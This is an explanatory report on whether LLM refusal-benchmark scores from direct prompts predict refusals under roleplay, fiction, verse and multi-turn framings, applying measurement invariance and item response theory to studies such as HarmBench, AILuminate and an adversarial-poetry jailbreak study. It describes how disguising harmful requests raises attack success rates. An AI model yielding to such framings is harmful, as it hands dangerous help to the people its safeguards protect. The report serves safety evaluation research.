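# Whether refusal scores from direct prompts carry over to roleplay, fiction and conversation

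## What a refusal score is and what it is taken to show

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests that researchers send to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to count how often it declines to help. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or for material that harasses someone, and the count is a rough check on whether that training worked. Most refusal benchmarks rely mainly on *direct prompts*, which state the harmful request openly in one message, with no story around it and no excuse for wanting the answer.

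People outside a test have little reason to ask directly. They may put the same request into a short story or work up to it over a long conversation, and sometimes the request reaches the model through other software, inside a document. A score on direct prompts can't show by itself whether the model refuses as often in those settings, so that has to be tested.

### From one request to a percentage

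*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is the simplest of the well-known benchmarks to follow from start to finish. It contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. A script sends each request to the model and stores the reply. A second language model, the *judge*, then takes the request and reply together and labels the reply "fulfillment" if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, and "refusal" otherwise. If the request is for a racist tweet, a reply that supplies the tweet counts as fulfillment even if it opens with an apology, and a reply that never supplies it counts as refusal even if it opens with "Sure".

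A model's *refusal rate* is the share of the 440 requests that it did not fulfil. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, fulfilled 30% of them, or about 132, so its refusal rate was 70%. Across the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from under 10% to more than half.

Much of the field reports the opposite number, the *attack success rate* (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. Lower is safer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour $y$, a model $f$ and a method $g$ of producing $N$ test messages $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

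$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),\,y)$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply, cut off after $T$ tokens (word fragments), and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The formula was designed to compare ways of attacking models, and HarmBench covers 18 such methods. One of them, "Direct Request", is a baseline that uses no attack, but a paper can still report its result as an "attack success rate".

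Refusal rate and attack success rate (ASR) add up to 100% only if the judge's rules count every reply as either a refusal or a success, but not both. Under the SORRY-Bench rule, a nonsensical reply counts as a refusal. Under the HarmBench rule, a clear attempt counts as a success for the attacker even if the code doesn't run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. They also found that the permitted length of the reply could shift ASR by up to 30% under the cruder text-matching rules of earlier papers, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

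The judge is also a source of error. Xie and colleagues compared judges against more than 7,000 human labels. Their chosen judge, a small model trained for the job, scored 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A search for stock refusal phrases scored 37. They also note that replies to reworded requests can be harder to label than replies to plain ones, which matters when comparing the two.

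### What the best-known sets contain

AdvBench is the oldest of the sets still in wide use. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it to test attacks, using about 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. The paper remarks that most safety-trained models will not produce such material "if queried directly". The set was designed around this, because if models already refuse the bare request, anything an attack extracts can be attributed to the attack. A high refusal rate on bare AdvBench prompts is therefore close to a design assumption, and not much of a discovery about a new model.

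The wording of the prompts also makes them easier to refuse. Every AdvBench request is a command. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench and found that both are full of phrases that make bad intent obvious. They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 entries are nearly identical to another entry, so AdvBench provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

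HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 behaviours, 400 of them in text and the rest built around images. Half of the text behaviours are "standard", meaning self-contained and modelled on AdvBench and a similar set. Another 100 concern copyrighted text. The last 100 are "contextual", meaning the request refers to a passage of background that comes before it. Mazeika and colleagues report considerably higher ASR on the contextual behaviours, but the requests themselves also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the added context.

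SORRY-Bench, also from 2024, phrases its 440 base requests as commands, then rewords each in the same 20 ways, including as role play. When Xie and colleagues turned the commands into questions, six of the eight models they tested this way refused more often, by up to 13 percentage points (pp).

AILuminate is the largest and most formal of these tests. The nonprofit MLCommons released the full version, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate*. It has 24,000 prompts, split evenly across 12 kinds of hazard. Half are for practice, and the other half stay secret so that developers can't train on them. Three contractors wrote most of the material with two imagined users in mind. The "naive" user asks directly, while the "knowledgeable" user knows a little about safety training and supplies a misleading context, such as a claimed occupation. Because the headline grade pools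 both users, it doesn't measure responses to direct prompts alone. Ghosh and colleagues mention separate grades for each user only as a possible improvement.

A panel of judge models decides which replies break the AILuminate rules. Under those rules, characters in a story may say things that the model may not say to a user in its own voice, so a robber in a scene can urge his accomplice on. The same scene could fail under another benchmark's rules, so a "fiction score" depends on the rules as well as on the model.

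The percentage of violating replies then becomes one of five grades. "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1%. The other four grades compare the model's percentage with that of a reference system, drawn from the best-scoring small models with openly available weights, so a model's grade can fall when those models improve. A model gets "Very Good" if its percentage is at most half the reference system's, and "Poor" if it is at least three times as high.

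All four sets test only single messages, apart from the background passages in HarmBench. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) describes HarmBench and AILuminate as "single-turn by design", and Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of conversations as one of AILuminate's limits.

### What readers take a score to show

Researchers still use all of these sets. Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main descendants, and research from April 2026, such as *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), still tests on both AdvBench and HarmBench. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, compared what the makers of seven leading models had published and found that most entries for safety and responsibility benchmarks were empty.

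Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues argued in *HELM Safety*, a third-party project from Stanford in November 2024, that the public needs the same tests run on every major model, and they put together a suite of five. Two of these are HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts that they chose as a heuristic "lower-bound" covering obviously harmful requests. The other three test social bias, resistance to recorded attempts by human testers to elicit harmful responses, and whether models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. The mean of the five scores is therefore not a refusal rate, although readers may well take it for one.

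The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies from A to F, and its expert reviewers received the HELM scores as part of the evidence. The scores below date from 31 May 2026 and run from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

| Model (company) | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
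| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Readers infer from numbers like these that a model with a high score will decline harmful requests in use. The Future of Life Institute says nearly the same when it explains why the HELM suite matters, claiming that strong performance demonstrates that a model's safety mechanisms reduce the risks its users face. Readers also infer that a model with a higher score is safer than one with a lower score. In its index, the institute lists Alibaba's "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance" among the company's achievements and advises Mistral to improve its weak results.

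The scores in the table are a reason for some care, because the models' order changes with the benchmark. DeepSeek's model scores well above Z.ai's on SimpleSafetyTests but well below it on HarmBench, and Mistral's scores 0.91 on the first and 0.47 on the second. Three models also tie for the top score on SimpleSafetyTests. Scores on the wider HELM mean are close together too. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, so their ranking depends on very small differences.

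The institutes qualify their claims about refusal scores. The Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance "a floor", which is reasonable if it means that a model that fails to refuse obviously harmful requests deserves suspicion. But even this modest reading assumes that a model that does badly on direct requests won't prove more robust than others when the requests are disguised.

Ghosh and colleagues want AILuminate's top-level grade to help non-experts decide whether to release or buy a system, but they warn that an expert attacker would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. Stanford HAI describes the grade as safety "under normal use". That description is loose, because contractors wrote the test's 24,000 prompts in the voice of malicious or vulnerable people. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which compares the ordinary grade with a score under deliberate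 attack, uses a more accurate term for the ordinary grade, "naïve Safety". According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the team behind AILuminate's 2024 predecessor had already listed ways that benchmark's results could give people a false sense of safety.

### The contexts in question

A request's *elicitation context* is the whole setting in which someone puts it to a model, including the wording, the framing, the number of messages, the format of the answer and any software between the person and the model. A harmless request, such as asking how to bake rye bread, can illustrate the main kinds of context.

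- **Plain request:** the user asks for the recipe.
- **Roleplay:** the user asks the model to play a village baker, and asks the baker for the recipe.
- **Fiction:** the user wants a story in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make the loaf.
- **Cover story:** the user claims to be a cookery teacher preparing a class. The claim may be true.
- **Several turns:** the conversation starts with the history of rye, moves on to flour and ovens, and reaches the recipe in the sixth message.
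- **Pipeline:** no person addresses the model at all. A program hands it a page from a cookbook with the instruction to fill in the missing steps, then passes the result to another program.

The information requested is the same in every case. If the request were for something harmful instead of bread, the roleplay, fiction and cover-story versions would be *disguised prompts*, in which the form hides or softens the purpose. The conversation and pipeline versions would be *embedded requests*, in which the harmful part is inside something larger. A prompt can be both, since a conversation may also be a roleplay.

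A model can be right to respond differently in different contexts. For example, it can reasonably refuse to give a method for poisoning someone but write a story about a poisoning, as long as the story contains no usable method. A fair comparison therefore has to keep the harmful content constant while the context changes. This is difficult, and the studies vary widely in how well they do it.

### Three claims of transfer

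"The score carries over" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for all three. In an imaginary example, model A gives unsafe answers to 5% of direct prompts and model B to 20%.

The strictest claim about the scores themselves is that their *levels* carry over. If A fails on about 5% of direct prompts and B on about 20%, they fail about as often when the same requests are framed as fiction. A weaker claim is that the *ordering* carries over. If fiction raises A's failure rate to 40% and B's to 60%, the direct scores badly underestimated both rates but still ranked the models correctly. If fiction instead raises A's rate to 60% and B's to 40%, anyone who chose A for a storytelling app because of its direct score chose the worse model.

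The remaining claim is that *one underlying trait*, a general disposition not to help with harm, produces the scores in both contexts. Psychologists call the property a test is meant to measure its *construct*, which here would be that disposition. The claim does not require scores to be equal in the two contexts. A harder mathematics exam lowers everyone's mark but still tests mathematics, and disguised prompts might likewise be a harder test of the same disposition.

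A matching order does not prove a common trait either. A's developer may have trained it to refuse harmful plain requests and, separately, harmful requests framed as fiction, while B's developer did neither. The two rankings would agree, but they would stop agreeing if a third developer did only one kind of training. A pair of averages is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. Psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, has methods for doing so under the name *measurement invariance*.

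Which claim matters depends on the decision. Somebody releasing a fiction-writing app needs the refusal rates themselves to carry over, because they need to know how often the app will fail. A buyer choosing between two vendors needs only the ranking of the models to carry over. A letter grade for a company, or the phrase "a safe model", assumes that the score reflects a single trait, because people apply such labels to contexts that nobody has tested.

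## How to test whether two contexts measure the same property

Nobody can observe a model's disposition directly, so researchers infer it from the number of refusals, much as psychologists infer anxiety from answers to a questionnaire. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to defend such inferences, which need what they called *construct validity*. They proposed embedding a claim about a test in a network of predictions, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026). For example, if a questionnaire measures negative emotion, people with diagnosed depression should tend to score high on it. A prediction is a stronger test of a theory if it would probably fail were the theory false.

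According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores that reflect the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and their pattern of agreement should distinguish them from scores that reflect other constructs (discriminant validity). For a refusal score, convergent evidence would be that models that refuse direct prompts more often also refuse disguised ones more often. Discriminant evidence would be that the score doesn't simply track how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate without recognising harm.

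Benchmark designers often skip this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it targets. With 29 expert reviewers, they reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined their target used a contested definition. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example, and no statistical method can settle what should count as harm.

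The two numbers also have to estimate comparable things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken mismatched attack success rates (ASRs) to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. Some papers give each attack a single attempt, while others count it as successful if any of many attempts works. If a study gave each direct prompt one try and each disguised prompt fifty, the disguise would look effective even if it had no effect.

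### Measurement invariance and its levels

Suppose the two scores are comparable in that sense. The formal condition for their measuring the same thing in the same way comes from the psychometrician William Meredith, who defined measurement invariance in 1993. In the notation of Sühr and colleagues, $X$ is the test score, $\xi$ the trait, $g$ the group that the test-taker belongs to, and $F$ the distribution of scores:

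$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

If a test measures the same trait in two groups, then once you know a test-taker's level of that trait, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score. If two pupils are equally good at arithmetic but the native English speaker is more likely to solve a certain word problem, the problem also measures English.

The same method can be applied to refusals, with models as the test-takers and contexts in place of groups. The same trained model can take the test in every context and so act as its own control, whereas a pupil belongs to only one language group, and researchers have to estimate which pupils in the two groups are equally able. Researchers can also check whether the models that score high in one context score high in the other, which is impossible when the groups consist of different people.

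Researchers usually test invariance in steps, using a simple equation for the score on each item. Here an item is one harmful request, and the score could be the share of ten attempts in which the model refuses it:

$$X_{ic} = \alpha_{ic} + \lambda_{ic}\,\xi + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

The intercept $\alpha_{ic}$ is the expected score on request $i$ in context $c$ for a model whose trait is zero. The loading $\lambda_{ic}$ is how much the score rises with each unit of the trait, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is error. Each level of invariance requires more of the equation to match across contexts and permits more comparisons.

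| Level | What must match across contexts | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which trait | Only the broad structure of the test |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other variables, and how far apart models are on it |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The spread of the errors as well | Raw scores, including how much they vary |

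A researcher first fits the equation with parameters that can differ between contexts, then forces them to be equal and checks how much worse the fit becomes. Researchers use conventional limits to decide how much worse is acceptable. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), a survey analysis across countries, accepted metric invariance only if a standard fit index with a maximum of 1 changed by less than 0.02, and scalar or strict invariance only if it changed by less than 0.01. It set similar limits on two other indices.

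The levels correspond only loosely to the three claims about refusal scores. For score levels to carry over from direct prompts to fiction, both the intercepts and the loadings have to match. The ordering of models can carry over even if both metric and scalar invariance fail, provided that the same single trait underlies the scores in both contexts. If fiction lowers every intercept, all models lose the same amount. If it changes the loadings, the gaps between models grow or shrink, but a model with more of the trait still scores higher as long as the loadings stay positive.

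Configural invariance doesn't establish that two contexts measure the same trait. A spelling test and an arithmetic test might have the same structure, each depending on a single trait, without measuring the same one. Because researchers can test every model in both contexts, they can estimate the trait each one measures and correlate the two estimates. A correlation near 1, after allowing for noise, is about the most direct evidence possible that the two traits are the same.

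### A worked example

A straight line is a poor description of refusals, because a probability can't go above 100%. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead. Its two-parameter version, applied to refusals, is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the trait being measured, a model's disposition not to help with harm. The *difficulty* $b$ is the level of the trait at which a model refuses the request half the time. The *discrimination* $a$ is how sharply the request separates models just above that level from models just below it. Roughly, $b$ corresponds to the intercept and $a$ to the loading. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, also fit a simpler version in which all items discriminate equally, and a fuller one with a floor for lucky guesses. A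 refusal test could need a floor too, since some scoring rules count a nonsensical reply as a refusal.

In a hypothetical example, model A has $\theta = 2$, model B has $\theta = 1$, and every request has $a = 2$. Direct prompts are easy to refuse, so they have $b = -1$. A refuses $\sigma(6) \approx 99.8\%$ of them, and B refuses $\sigma(4) \approx 98.2\%$. If disguising the requests only raises the difficulty to $b = 1$, A's refusal rate falls to 88% and B's to 50%.

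The disguise has not changed either model. A is still one unit above B on the trait, and their log-odds (the quantity inside the brackets of $\sigma$) still differ by exactly 2. But B's ASR has risen from 1.8% to 50%, and the gap between the models has grown from less than 2 pp to 38 pp, so someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that the disguise had exposed a special weakness in B. The gap was small before because the curve is almost flat near 100%, where large differences in the trait produce tiny differences in the score.

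The percentages would be the same if the requests had stayed as easy to refuse as before and each model's $\theta$ had dropped by 2. The formula depends only on the difference $\theta - b$, so these data can't show whether disguise makes requests harder to refuse or weakens the model's disposition to refuse. These are two descriptions of the same result unless the researcher has some requests whose difficulty is known not to change.

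We next add a second trait, $\varphi$, that affects only responses to disguised prompts, for example how readily a model notices a harmful purpose inside a story. The chance of refusing a disguised prompt becomes $\sigma(2(\theta + \varphi - b))$, and the formula for direct prompts stays the same. In this example, A is poor at noticing such purposes, with $\varphi = -1.5$, and B is fairly good, with $\varphi = 0.5$.

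| Model | Direct | Disguised, one trait | Disguised, two traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 88% | 27% |
| B | 98.2% | 50% | 73% |

B now refuses far more of the disguised requests than A does, and the direct scores contain no hint of it.

So a higher ASR under disguise isn't enough to show that the disguised test measures a different property. A change in the models' ranking is much better evidence. If model A has more of a trait than model B, and refusal depends only on that trait and rises with it on both tests, then no change in difficulty can put B's true refusal rate above A's. If B still scores higher by more than chance would explain, something besides that trait must be affecting the scores. The cause could lie outside the models. For example, if the judge misreads A's style of fiction, A's score will drop even though its behaviour is fine.

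The absence of a swap is weaker evidence. With $\varphi = -0.3$ instead of $-1.5$, A would still refuse more of the disguised prompts than B (80% versus 73%), even though the second trait affected both scores.

### When single requests behave differently

The same logic applies to individual requests. In psychometrics, an item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when test-takers from different groups have the same trait level but different chances of giving a particular response to it. Testing for DIF across framings would show whether a fictional frame makes every request harder to refuse by about the same amount or mainly affects particular requests.

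Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used this method on HarmBench, but with developers as the groups. They took 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench requests, sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability, and compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 within each band. Thirteen requests still showed a difference between the developers. When they instead matched models on separate scores for plain requests, requests with background text and copyright requests, only one still did. One explanation is that HarmBench's total score combines different abilities, so models with equal totals could differ in each ability. Stewart and colleagues don't treat this as settled, because the separate scores are calculated from the same requests being tested and could hide a real difference between the developers.

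They simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which no request favoured either developer, to see what chance could produce, and flagged only the requests that stood out from those simulations. A test of whether models change rank between contexts needs a similar baseline, in which the models' true order stays the same and only noise changes their measured order.

Studies of rankings often use the opposite baseline, randomly shuffled rankings. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models questions about cultural values and ranked the models separately for each role and topic. They also ranked 11 of the models separately for each of two languages and temperatures. The rankings agreed more than shuffled ones would, even though scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, so here the ordering carried over when the levels didn't. But this test only shows that the rankings have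 something in common, and two contexts could pass it even if several models truly changed places.

### Noise, bunched scores and small samples

Noise makes two tests look less alike than they are. The standard formula for this effect, *attenuation*, uses the *reliability* of each test, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

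Suppose direct and disguised prompts measure exactly the same trait, so the true correlation is 1, but their scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The observed correlation will be around 0.63, so a correlation that low doesn't prove that the prompts measure two different traits.

The formula can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models to describe their own tendencies, including how cautious they are, and had people rate their actual answers. The ratings had reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62, which capped the expected correlations between self-descriptions and ratings at between 0.55 and 0.78. For caution, the most reliably rated trait, the observed correlation was -0.14. Noise can't plausibly reduce a strong relationship to that, so the models'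 own accounts of their caution were a poor guide to how cautious people found them.

Refusal scores are noisy partly because a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open-weight models. Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of each word is) and with five random seeds (starting points for the random draws). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label.

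That range includes many requests that only moved into or out of the middle category, partial help, and did not flip between refusal and compliance. The average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests still changed label from seed to seed, compared with 13% to 24% at the highest temperature. Some of the changes came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical replies.

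How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. It affects a model's overall refusal rate fairly little. Even if the model's responses to a quarter of the 876 requests were as random as coin tosses, the differences would mostly cancel out, and the rate would typically vary by less than 1 pp from run to run. On a test of 100 requests, it would vary by about 2.5 pp, which is enough to reorder models with similar rates.

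Claims about single requests, or about how many traits a test measures, are much more vulnerable to noise from running each request only once. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, simulated models that differed on only one trait, then looked for that trait in the simulated answers. The strongest pattern in the data accounted for 24% of the variation when each request ran once and 73% when each ran ten times. A researcher with single-run data could easily mistake the noise for additional traits.

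When scores on the direct test are bunched near zero failures, it may correlate poorly with the disguised test even if both depend on the same trait. In the worked example, A would give on average 0.2 unsafe answers to 100 direct prompts and B would give 1.8. If the answers are independent, B will do at least as well as A by luck in about one test in four, so the direct test doesn't rank the two models reliably. Current benchmarks have this problem. Stewart and colleagues began with four sets of harmful requests from the HELM Safety suite and had to drop three, because the average model passed 92% to 94% of the items, which left too little variation to analyse.

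Researchers can repeat a prompt a thousand times, but they can't easily find more independently trained language models. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.3 to 0.9. With five, the range is much wider. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the differences between five models would hold up if the benchmark or the software around the model changed. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

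Even these intervals are too narrow if the models are related. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so OpenAI's 21 models in the HarmBench analysis aren't 21 independent data points. The same is true of one model run at several temperatures.

### Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Psychometricians disagree about how much invariance a fair comparison needs, and AI researchers now do too. Sühr and colleagues take a strict view, calling invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. They argue that researchers shouldn't assume it even between two language models, because developers fine-tune their models on different data.

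The machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt, whose 2025 work Sühr and colleagues discuss as the main alternative, argues more modestly that a benchmark can be useful if it ranks models reliably, whatever its scores measure. In support of this view, when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues reply that later work found cases where performance on the old and new tests was unrelated or inversely related, and that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Their reply has some force for refusals, because safety training differs between developers.

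In practice, exact equality almost never holds, and a large enough sample will reveal even trivial differences. Researchers therefore use cut-offs, which leave room for judgment. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate survey answers from men and women and tested invariance between the two groups. Requiring equal loadings lowered the fit index only slightly, from 0.954 to 0.953. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it to 0.932, about twice the drop that the stricter convention allows. The paper reports "limited evidence for scalar invariance" but still lists its hypothesis as supported.

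The usual compromise is *partial invariance*. A researcher finds a set of items that work the same way in both groups, called *anchors*, and uses them to put the two groups on one scale. The remaining items may have different intercepts or loadings in each group, so one item that works differently doesn't invalidate the comparison.

It's less clear that this can work for disguised prompts. An anchor would be a request that is as easy to refuse in a story as when stated openly, but a disguise is meant to make every request harder to refuse. A researcher could allow for one overall shift in difficulty and look for requests that depart from it, but the shift itself could still reflect either harder requests or weaker dispositions to refuse.

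How strict the test of refusal scores should be depends on the claim they support. Using scores from direct prompts to forecast a failure rate in another context requires scalar invariance, meaning that models with the same underlying tendency to refuse have the same expected score in both contexts. People disguise harmful requests to make the same model refuse less often, which would violate this condition. Choosing the safer of two models doesn't require scalar invariance, as long as no second trait reverses their order in the new context.

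### What researchers have tested so far

Most invariance research on language models concerns questionnaires written for people. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that the most basic question for such tests is whether a construct such as personality means the same thing for a model as for a human. The results give reason to doubt that it does. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer workplace surveys and checked whether the answers grouped together as the surveys' design implies they should. On a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work, the match averaged 0.86 out of 1, but random groupings averaged 0.76, and only 27 of the 37 models did better than chance.

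Translated benchmarks are closer to the problem of framing, because the same models answer the same questions in different forms. Dhar and colleagues gave about 100 models mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. They compared how the items ranked in each language, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement for the mathematics problems was 0.54 on difficulty but only 0.19 on discrimination. Problems that are hard in one language therefore tend to be hard in another, but the problems that best separate strong models from weak ones often differ. Since discrimination corresponds to the loadings, metric invariance looks doubtful even for school mathematics, where every question has a right answer.

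The nearest thing to an invariance test on refusals is the study by Zhang and colleagues. They put 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of commercial models, with ten runs per request. Their formula extends the two-parameter curve with terms for language. For model $j$, request $i$ and language $L$, the probability of a safe answer is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

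Here $\alpha_i$ is discrimination, $\theta_j$ is the model's trait in English, and $\beta_i$ is the request's difficulty in English. The term $\gamma_L$ is how much harder a language makes all requests for all models, and $\tau_{iL}$ is DIF, the extra difficulty of one request in one language. The term $\delta_{jL}$ is how much better or worse one model does in a language than its English results would predict. It matters most for whether rankings carry over, because it can change the order of the models, while the other two language terms affect every model alike.

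Zhang and colleagues chose as anchors the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, and allowed even these to deviate slightly. This approach is a form of partial invariance, though they call their way of choosing anchors a heuristic.

They found differences of each kind. Some of the DIF came from bad translation. In one case, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. The models also differed in which language they were weakest in. GPT models often gave the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, but Grok models did worst in English, with 22% unsafe answers compared with 12% in Bengali. In all, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These configurations come from only 16 base models, most of them run at several temperature settings, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

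A translated request still states its purpose openly, so these results don't show how fiction or roleplay would affect refusals. But the formula would work just as well for framings as for languages. Fitting it would require running the same requests several times in each framing on many unrelated models.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench's plain requests and its requests with background text form separate but related factors, though the two sets contain different requests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to results from 192 models on eight benchmarks, but they also didn't put the same requests through several framings. Studies that do reword the same requests mostly report average scores, which can show that models' rankings change but not which requests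 are responsible.

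## The same requests in verse, tales and scholarly prose

Three studies by Icaro Lab, a group of AI safety researchers mostly at DEXAI and Sapienza University of Rome, come closer to the missing experiment than most. The group disguised harmful requests as verse, stories and scholarly prose, and published both average and per-model scores. It did not publish each model's result on each request, so nobody can fit an IRT model to the tables. But the tables are enough to check whether models keep their ranking when the form changes, and whether models that resist one disguise tend to resist another.

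### 1,200 requests as prose and as poems

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 requests from the AILuminate benchmark, 100 for each of its 12 hazards. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each request as a poem, and the researchers sent both versions once to each of 25 models from nine developers, producing about 60,000 replies. The researchers also wrote 20 poems themselves, in English and Italian, on a separate set of harmful requests.

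Three open-weight models judged whether each reply was unsafe, and the majority label was used. As a check, five people labelled 600 of the replies. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the people and the judge models but give no figure. Elsewhere they say that people rated 5% of all replies, which would be about 3,000. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, so each helped label its own replies, though it couldn't outvote the other two.

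The mean attack success rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse, so the score levels didn't carry over. The ratio of verse to prose scores also varied by model. xAI's Grok 4 gave about twice as many unsafe answers in verse as in prose, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gave 19 times as many. The paper's title calls the method universal, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers in verse (0.60%) than in prose (2.27%).

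The prose versions aren't all direct prompts, because AILuminate's "knowledgeable" user may supply a cover story, so the 8.08% already includes some disguised requests.

Verse also affected some topics more than others. Requests for sexual content had the second-highest ASR of the 12 hazards in prose and the lowest in verse. Privacy requests ranked in the middle in prose, with an ASR of 8%, and highest in verse, at 53%. If verse had made every request harder to refuse by the same amount, the hazards would have stayed in roughly the same order. These are averages over 100 requests and 25 models, so they don't show which requests were affected differently, but they suggest that the differential item functioning described earlier is common here.

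### Which models changed places

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two tests put the models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ models and no ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlations in this section were calculated for this report from the published scores. The correlation between prose and verse over the 25 models is 0.77, based on squared rank differences that sum to 591.5. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2-exp account for nearly half of that sum.

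The table shows five of the models whose ranks changed most, where rank 1 is the safest. The last column gives the change in the log-odds of a safe answer. A uniform increase in difficulty would lower these log-odds by about the same amount for every model.

| Model | Prose ASR | Verse ASR | Prose rank | Verse rank | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% | 7 | 1 | +1.3 |
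| Qwen3 Max | 2.93% | 55.44% | 8 | 14 | -3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-exp | 7.52% | 71.94% | 13 | 23 | -3.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.52% | 49.61% | 20 | 13 | -2.0 |
| Grok 4 | 16.04% | 34.40% | 22 | 9 | -1.0 |

In the most informative pair, Grok 4 failed more than twice as often as DeepSeek V3.2-exp in prose but less than half as often in verse. The gaps are about 9 percentage points in prose and 38 in verse, and with 1,200 requests per score, chance would typically move either gap by only 1 or 2 points. Something besides a single trait and a change in difficulty must therefore have affected at least one of the scores, as in the two-trait version of the worked example.

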